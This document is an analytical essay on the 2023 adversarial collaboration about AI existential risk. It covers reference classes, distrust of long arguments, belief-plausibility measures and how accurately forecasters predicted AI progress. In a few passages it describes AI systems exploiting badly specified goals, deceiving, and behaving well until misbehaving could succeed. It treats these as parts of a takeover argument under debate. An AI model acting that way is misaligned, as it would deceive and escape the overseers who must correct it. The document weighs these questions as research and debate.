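Assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises requires accepting a kind of reasoning that many skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration distrusted from the start, because it runs through a chain of events that nobody has observed. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement about AI risk, the last being that the two groups disagree about broader matters, such as which evidence to trust and which past cases resemble an unusual event. Their evidence for this explanation is mostly remarks that participants made in calls, on the forum and in the final survey, so it is softer than the forecasts.

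### What each side treats as normal

The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Ash, one of them, wrote that people underestimate how long it takes to adopt something completely new, and that anything an AI invented would also take time to build and deploy. The forecasts reflect this assumption. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of cost, a collective decision or some other obstacle. The median concerned participant gave a 4% chance.

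Skeptics also doubted that theory could reveal much about a complicated future. Blake told a concerned participant that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", though Blake made an exception for theories grounded in something like mathematics. Gus distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college, and doubted that the two sides would ever resolve their disagreement about instrumental convergence.

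The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought the case for concern was short and simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter.

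Both the skeptics and the concerned group used theory as well as data. Among the skeptics, Kim suggested that AIs intent on preserving themselves would stop anyone from building deadlier ones. Ash argued that violence is usually an inefficient way to get things, which is one reason predators choose their attacks carefully. Dean thought deception would take up so much of a system's resources that a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. Nobody has tested these claims on an AI capable of taking over, so anyone who gives untested arguments less weight should give these less weight too. In the concerned group, Pascal, for example, listed a measured trend, the growth in computing power, among the best arguments for concern.

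### Which past cases are comparable?

Participants compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, the economic growth that followed other inventions, the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Blake cited Y2K as a doom scenario with little bearing on reality. The example is ambiguous because organizations spent years fixing their software beforehand, which may partly explain why little went wrong.

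The comparison with other species is also less clear than it first looks. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to eradicate every last cockroach, when most of them live nowhere near people. The historical record rarely changed anyone's mind during the study, but one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. This information made the concerned side's favorite comparison less alarming.

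Even where the comparison holds, it supports a loss of control better than it supports extinction. Teshi, another concerned participant, expected AI's aims to shape the planet much as human aims do now, which might not meet the study's definition of an existential catastrophe. AI also differs in that we get to create the new agents ourselves, a point that a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made about a similar comparison with colonial conquest.

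Wesley concluded that because different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities, nobody should start with an extreme one. That seems right, and it is a bigger problem for the skeptic who estimates 0.0001% than for the one who estimates 2%.

### The case for discounting theory

Stella, a concerned participant whom the organizers had asked for the skeptics' best arguments, gave one of the clearest statements of the case against theory. Stella wrote that many arguments for AI risk take several steps without direct evidence and depend on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of this type are often wrong. A vague word can hide a gap in the reasoning. For example, someone might show that AI will become "intelligent" in the sense of passing difficult exams, and then reason as if it will also be able to outwit governments.

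History offers plenty of failed predictions. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But his error is also a reason to be wary of the historical record, since he started from a real trend and projected it too far. It also isn't clear how heavily to discount long arguments. Stella's claim that they are "often wrong" is plausible, but nobody in the debate offered a count, so we can't tell whether to divide a forecast by two or by a thousand.

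The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a justified way to put a number on the risk. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses as a reference class, but the estimate is still accurate enough for the insurer's purposes. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

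A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though nobody has seen one destroy a civilization. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no comparable model for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and government.

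The asteroid example also shows that an untested conclusion can deserve some confidence when people have tested the parts of the argument for it. Some parts of the argument for AI catastrophe have more support than others. There is good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but much less about whether a far more capable system would seek power over people. It makes sense to judge each step separately and to trust the first more than the second.

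A good track record doesn't make up for the lack of a reference class or a model when a forecaster estimates the risk of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them all exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error. A forecaster could therefore report every one-in-100,000 risk as 1% and still have an excellent record.

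Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection pushes estimates up. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, they write, giving a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment. If so, a hundred worried researchers provide less evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view independently. Selection may distort the skeptics' views as well. Superforecasters earned their reputations in tournaments with short-run questions, on which the status quo often holds, so the tournaments may reward people who are slow to expect upheaval.

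None of this shows that the risk is low. If no method can justify a number, the skeptics' 0.12% is as unsupported as the concerned group's 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on possible overestimates because advocates use high numbers to justify restricting what other people do, and they think the burden of proof lies with those advocates. That is a reasonable principle for policy, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader of their essay pointed out, uncertainty applies in both directions, and this claim is an untested forecast too.

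### The case for using theory anyway

Hickman's reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities are useful even for events without a clear reference class. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news reports conflicted on whether it would. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, and their estimate jumped overnight to 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. A single number let readers follow the overall effect of confusing evidence. But those forecasters could watch the crisis develop over weeks, and they soon learned the outcome. Without similar feedback, changes in the estimated probability of extinction from AI could reflect fashion as easily as evidence.

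Numbers make mistakes easier to find, as an example in Hickman's reply shows. Hickman imagines someone who puts AI extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would move to one in a thousand if the attack occurred. Hickman calls this a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold one. The forecasts are also inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's supposed current forecast. Nobody could have noticed these problems if the person had only said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry them more.

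A stronger reason to use theory is that AI might change too much for the record to be a good guide. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes this argument in his essay series *More Is Different for AI*. The title borrows a phrase from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems can behave in ways their small parts do not. For example, a little uranium is harmless, but enough of it packed together starts a chain reaction. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) likewise claims that machine learning systems will often gain abilities nobody designed, simply because developers make them larger.

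Steinhardt contrasts an "engineering" approach, which reasons from current systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which asks how a very advanced system would behave. If scaling has repeatedly produced surprises, an engineer who takes that record seriously should expect more of them, and so can't rely on current systems alone. Steinhardt therefore adds two other guides, or anchors: human behavior and thought experiments about an ideal optimizer. Steinhardt thinks the thought experiments are better for seeing the broad shape of a problem than its details, and that people who favor philosophy undervalue data. On this view, researchers can use thought experiments to decide what to look for, but need experiments to judge how far to believe them.

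*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) questions whether these new abilities should be called emergent. It distinguishes doing "more with more", such as adding a separate skill for each new task, from doing "more with less". Mathematicians seem intelligent because they do the latter, explaining a great deal with a few basic ideas. Steinhardt's argument doesn't depend on the label, because it requires only that larger systems do things people failed to foresee. But expecting danger requires a further argument, since a larger model could also turn out to be unexpectedly easy to control.

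Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on theory far more heavily. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. They don't claim to know when or how. They say some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not, just as we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt even though we don't know where each molecule will go.

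We can confidently predict that an ice cube will melt, without predicting the details, because we have watched many melt and physicists have tested the laws involved in many other ways. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the book's confidence has to come from its premises: that training gives a system goals its developers did not intend, that a superhuman system pursuing those goals would leave no room for people, and that developers would get no second attempt. The ice cube comparison shows that a confident prediction without details is possible, but not that we can make one about superintelligence.

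People concerned about AI risk also worry that waiting for proof may mean waiting too long, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive only when it is too late to act. People can learn from the first failures with little harm if those failures are small and visible, but there might be no useful warning if a capable system would behave well until misbehaving was sure to succeed. Both possibilities are theories about systems that don't exist yet, so a person who insists on waiting for demonstrations is also relying on a theory that they will come early enough.

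To see what heavy discounting implies, suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 50% if the argument for catastrophe is basically sound, and about zero otherwise.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.24% | 0.12% |

If a sound argument would mean a 50% chance that AI kills nearly everyone this century, the skeptics' final median of 0.12% implies about a one in 400 chance that the argument is sound. The fact that arguments like this are often wrong could easily justify 5%, but it seems too weak to justify one in 400 on its own. A skeptic can reply that 50% is too high, because the argument might be sound and the disaster still come after 2100 or leave many survivors. If that figure were 5% instead, the skeptics' median would imply a 2.4% chance that the argument is sound. Giving a 5% chance of soundness to every alarming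 argument of similar length would also mean expecting about one in 20 of them to be right, which may be too many. General distrust of theory can therefore explain a low forecast, but a forecast as low as 0.12% also needs specific reasons to think that AI would not kill nearly everyone this century.

### Do the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects?

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group uses theory because it has to argue against precedent, not because it is especially fond of theory. Nobody has built AI as capable as people in every respect, and no supply chain runs from end to end without human workers. A skeptic can just point to this record, but someone who expects the future to differ from it has to explain why, and the explanation will probably have several steps.

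This is at least part of the answer, and it fits the fact that skeptics also turned to theory when they discussed what a superhuman AI would want, where they had no record to cite. But a superforecaster replied that the difficulty of defending the concerned group's position doesn't make it any more likely to be true. If long arguments about the future usually fail, then needing one counts against the position, and so does failing to persuade careful people who have spent many hours on it, even if the organizers picked those people for their skepticism.

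A different reader raised the possibility that the concerned group trusts long chains of reasoning only when the subject is AI, in which case they may just be attached to the conclusion. If they trust such reasoning on most subjects, they may be mistaken but are at least consistent. Nobody has checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists as open questions whether the difference between the groups would appear in other debates, whether training or personality explains it, and whether people who trust theory forecast more or less accurately.

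These questions look testable. Researchers could give both groups multi-step arguments about subjects unrelated to AI, including some that go against precedent, on questions that resolve within a year or two, and then see who finds the arguments convincing and who turns out to be right. For now there is only speculation. The superforecaster wondered whether studying academic philosophy makes people wary, because the field is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their proponents and hardly anyone else. Members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk at length, have agreed on some large questions, which might make them more optimistic about argument. They may agree because they are finding the truth, or only because similar people gather there.

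### What podcast guests disagree about

Evidence from outside the forecasting studies complicates the idea that one side reasons from theory and the other from facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarize each guest's views and break them into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version. Each premise was a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition.

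On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired the arguments from each side, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and found that the conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. The table compares what speakers talked about with where they disagreed. Definitions make up the small remainder.

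| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers mentioned facts most often, but they disagreed mostly about how things work and what will happen. More facts about current AI systems will therefore resolve little of the disagreement unless they bear on those causal claims. The result also makes it unlikely that people disagree about existential risk mainly because they want different things.

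Across all the AI topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Pessimists might be expected to use more premises if they have to argue against precedent, but the difference is small. Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts and causal claims, so at least on this podcast, the optimists were not noticeably more factual.

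A dispute over evidence can look like a dispute over facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies and will do so again. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI is impossible to control permanently, argued that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Koçak and colleagues classify one root disagreement between them as factual, namely whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks with no recovery. Yet the two could agree on every past countermeasure and still disagree about whether those cases are evidence about AI. The study's five categories don't include a separate one for disputes about what counts as evidence, so we can't learn from it how common such disputes are.

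Another reason for caution is that podcast guests may give an audience reasons that sound good instead of the ones that convinced them. Most of the paired speakers also never debated each other, so some apparent contradictions might have disappeared in conversation. The extraction itself seems fairly reliable. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

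### Separating evidence from ignorance

Part of the trouble may be that a single probability mixes what a forecaster knows with what they don't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than one number. If a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides, how likely is a roll to show a star?

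- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one side definitely has one, so it is 1/6, or about 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6, or about 67%.
- A *probability* has to include some guess about the hidden sides. If they resemble the visible ones, it is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much we don't know. If we could see all six sides, the three numbers would be the same.

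Lohn applies this to the 2023 study by dividing each forecast into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. These hypothetical figures reproduce the two groups' starting medians:

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
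| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

Here the two groups have exactly the same belief in catastrophe, though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. The skeptics think they have good evidence that things will be fine, while the concerned think almost nobody knows anything. Two groups like this should spend their time on the evidence for safety. But the figures only show what is possible, since nobody asked the participants for them. Lohn expects that the real groups also differed in belief, because the concerned put so much weight on the history of other species.

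The method doesn't avoid the argument about theory either. A concerned participant might count instrumental convergence as evidence for catastrophe, while a skeptic might count it as ignorance because nobody has tested it. Similarly, the answer of 1/3 for the die depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank would say about 42%. Choosing between those answers requires a theory about how the manufacturer made the die, much as forecasting AI risk requires a theory about whether future AI will resemble existing technologies.

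Combining experts' beliefs is harder still. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because two independent sources support it and neither opposes it. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on how their conflict is handled. Lohn acknowledges that such methods can give strange results, and that forecasters have had much less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability.

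Still, the main recommendation is easy to follow. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't, as well as how likely it is. A skeptic who puts the probability at 0.1% would then have to say whether they know of good reasons to expect safety or just haven't heard a convincing reason to expect disaster. Someone who puts it at 25% would have to say how much of that number comes from evidence and how much from not knowing.

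## Who predicted AI progress better, and does that show who is right about risk?

Nobody has tested whether people who trust theory forecast better than people who trust the historical record, but the 2022 tournament allows a partial check on its two groups, superforecasters and experts. Some of its questions had deadlines only two or three years away. If either group had done clearly better on those, that would be some reason to trust it more about 2100. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

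### A tie on 38 questions

The 38 resolved questions, out of 172, covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The total of 172 presumably counts each question's separate parts and deadlines. Participants gave probabilities for yes-or-no events and ranges of values for quantities and dates. A forecast scored well if it put a lot of probability on or near what happened. The institute reports the gaps between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread, so that it can combine results from questions as different as the price of hydrogen and a score on a math test into one figure.

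Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly equal in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

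Yet individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Most sensible people score well on such questions, so we learn little about who would notice a sharp break with the past. We would expect a tie even if one group were much better at spotting such breaks, and AI was the subject on which the past few years differed most from the years before.

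### Both groups underestimated AI

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. A fourth question was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the real one.

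| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching the gold-medal standard was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced on July 21, 2025 that a Google DeepMind model had reached it. OpenAI had published its own result two days earlier. Both companies' models scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems (Willison, 2025).

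An earlier analysis, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), compared the same tournament forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2024 with those of the Metaculus crowd, which by August 2023 had an extra year of information. True values should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. The experts looked better, but they too had been overconfident that scores would stay below their upper estimates.

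The superforecasters' first forecast for the MATH benchmark was worse. Before talking to anyone, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. A model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50% at about the time these forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time. Hearing such news early is an advantage of following a field closely, but it is different from understanding where the field will be in 80 years.

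The evidence on whether experts beat generalists at forecasting AI is also mixed. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join, above the tournament's AI experts and about level with Steinhardt's own forecasts. A year earlier, Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that experts were underestimating progress even more than forecasters were. The tournament's experts, by contrast, wrote down numbers and had some money at stake. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

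Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress. In the Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked how well a model would do by January 2025 on the harder QuALITY questions. The 36 people who answered predicted a score of 80.6, and the result was 69.7. The scoring rule may have differed from the tournament's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

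The climate questions suggest another reason for caution about the experts' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both climate and AI, and on climate this made their forecasts less accurate. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so one group's mistakes don't discredit the other. But specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, in which case the AI experts scored better partly because their technology happened to advance quickly.

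### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

The institute also checked whether participants whose short-run forecasts were more accurate gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. It sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy, compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100, and found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

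This means neither side can claim that the best forecasters have turned out to agree with it, but it is much weaker evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Superforecasters and experts had equal scores and very different views on AI risk, which by itself pulls the correlation toward zero. The score is also a rough measure of skill, because it is based on 38 questions, many of them easy, and results on topics like hydrogen prices are little evidence of someone's judgment of AI. Rough measures tend to hide relationships that exist.

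The Forecasting Research Institute found earlier that the best reciprocal scorers, who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The 2025 report instead compares forecasts with events, and by that measure the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give lower estimates.

Another survey casts doubt on using skill at predicting one's peers as a stand-in for accuracy. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about the prospects for computer systems with minds, and had them predict how others in their field would answer. Of about 50 correlations between skill at these predictions and the experts' own views, four passed the usual test of significance, when chance alone would produce two or three. None passed a stricter test that accounts for the number of correlations checked. At least on this subject, experts who predicted their peers well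 did not tend toward any particular view. Where skill at predicting peers and accuracy about real events disagree about whom to trust, accuracy about real events should count for more, even though it has been measured on few questions.

### How much evidence is in four AI questions?

Many people conclude that because the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, they probably underestimate the danger too. This follows only if the AI questions provide enough independent evidence of a real difference in judgment, errors about timing carry over to risk, and skill shown over three years lasts over many decades.

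We can use likelihood ratios to estimate how much evidence the AI questions provide. The experts gave the MATH result a probability 2.3 times as high as the superforecasters did. The ratio is 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65. Someone initially undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would then be more than 98% confident in the experts' view.

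But the results are far from independent. Steinhardt's account shows that by mid-2023 the records on both MATH and MMLU came from versions of one model, GPT-4. Anyone who underestimated how much large language models would improve was bound to get several questions wrong at once. If the four questions count as only one, the ratio is about 3 and the undecided person ends up at roughly 74%. The right figure is somewhere between that and the one that assumes independence.

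The forecasters' answers weren't independent of one another either. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, looked at a question about when an "advanced AI" would exist, able among other things to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. Thirty estimates that converged through discussion are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones. The experts' estimates were limited instead by sample size, since only nine experts answered this question and only five answered another on AGI.

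The calculation also treats the two groups' views as the only ones available. The experts underestimated progress too, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of about one in four. Someone who had expected faster progress than either group would have done better than both. If underestimating AI is a reason to raise one's estimate of risk, both groups have reason to raise theirs, and the gap between them could remain.

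### Does an error about timing carry over to risk?

The survey that followed the tournament gives a rough indication of how much the superforecasters should change their estimate of extinction by 2100 if they accept that AI is moving much faster than they thought. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who took it gave a median 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrived by then.

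Someone who held all three of those views would have to put the chance of extinction without AGI by 2070 at about 0.11%. We can then see what happens if that person becomes more confident that AGI is coming and nothing else changes.

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 13% (their answer) | 0.225% |
| 26% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 1% |

Doubling the chance of AGI raises the risk by only about half. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still put the risk at 1%, half the 2% that experts gave without assuming anything about when AGI arrives.

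The table probably understates the effect, because it doesn't distinguish AGI in 2030 from AGI in 2069. An earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. Faster progress may also raise someone's estimate of the risk from AGI itself, but only if they think it leaves too little time to solve the problem of control. A benchmark score won't show whether they are right about that.

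The survey's medians are also too inconsistent to rely on heavily. More than a third of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about a quarter gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. No one person could consistently hold both estimates, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. These answers can show that a large error in timing need not produce a large error in risk, but we can't use them to work out the right size of the correction.

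Predicting benchmark scores is also different from predicting when AGI will arrive. Some people expect AGI to be far off because they expect scores to rise slowly, and others because they think scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. The first reason has become considerably weaker since 2022, but someone who held the second could have predicted every score correctly without changing their timeline. The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a researcher who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades, and whose disagreement with the more worried Eli Lifland is largely about how much benchmarks mean.

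### A test with worried forecasters

In a survey reported by Epoch AI, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Their views were nearly opposite to those of the tournament's superforecasters, which makes the two groups useful to compare. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

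| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
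| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The typical benchmark forecast was close, with one clear miss on cybersecurity. This shows that people can be very worried about AI and still forecast its near future well, which is some evidence against the suspicion that they are carried away by a story. But it doesn't show that worry made these forecasters accurate, because they were looking only a year ahead, when fast progress was already obvious, and the survey had no comparable group of skeptics. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The later group had a small edge, but it was not statistically significant.

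The forecasters were good at predicting benchmark scores, but their errors on other questions matter more for the question of risk, because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how companies, governments and attackers use it and respond to it. The forecasters expected about half the revenue that AI companies achieved and about three times the public concern that pollsters found. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did.

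### Does forecasting skill last for decades?

Even a large, well-chosen set of short-run questions would not show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over 80. Hadshar notes that superforecasters' record comes mainly from questions about politics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects like AI, to long horizons, or to events unlike anything in the past. Forecasting human extinction from AI by 2100 involves all three. The experts have no long-run forecasting record either.

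Scoring forecasts from decades ago would help, but most of them were too vague. An Open Philanthropy study quotes a 1964 prediction that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Something like the internet did develop over those years, but the prediction could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

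*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate track records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would do much to fix the shortage of independent questions. They would help less with judging forecasts that look 80 years ahead, and the same work calls extending these methods to long-run questions "an open problem".

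The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and will at least show whether people who did well over three years also do well over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If it happens, the experts will have given it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a 99% chance and the experts 91%, a difference so small that hardly anyone should change their mind about which group to trust. The experts' 9% is also the median of just five people's forecasts, and the answer depends on one philosopher's judgment.

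## Has faster AI progress changed the forecasts?

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, which has sped up since. People forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, how much it will change society, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and they can revise one of these forecasts without revising the others. Faster progress therefore need not have raised forecasts of AI risk.

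### Researchers expected AI sooner and kept the same 5%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers responded, and in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 did. Many of the questions were repeated from a 2016 survey.

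One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening moved from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then to 2047 over the next 14 months.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
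| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers giving it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The dates themselves are unreliable because they vary with the wording of the question. Researchers gave dates about 70 years apart for AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation, though these sound like nearly the same achievement. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because Grace and colleagues asked the same questions both times. Even the 34-year answer was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

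Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, with no date specified, and estimate its long-run effect. A researcher who moved their forecast of its arrival from 2060 to 2047 therefore had no reason to change the 5%, unless they thought that an early arrival was itself more dangerous.

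The median held steady, but researchers' answers did shift somewhat. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5%, and the median can stay there while answers on either side change. The mean fell, and fewer researchers gave 10% or more. They also became slightly less confident of extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have moved away from extremes in general. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but the researchers it added held similar views to the rest.

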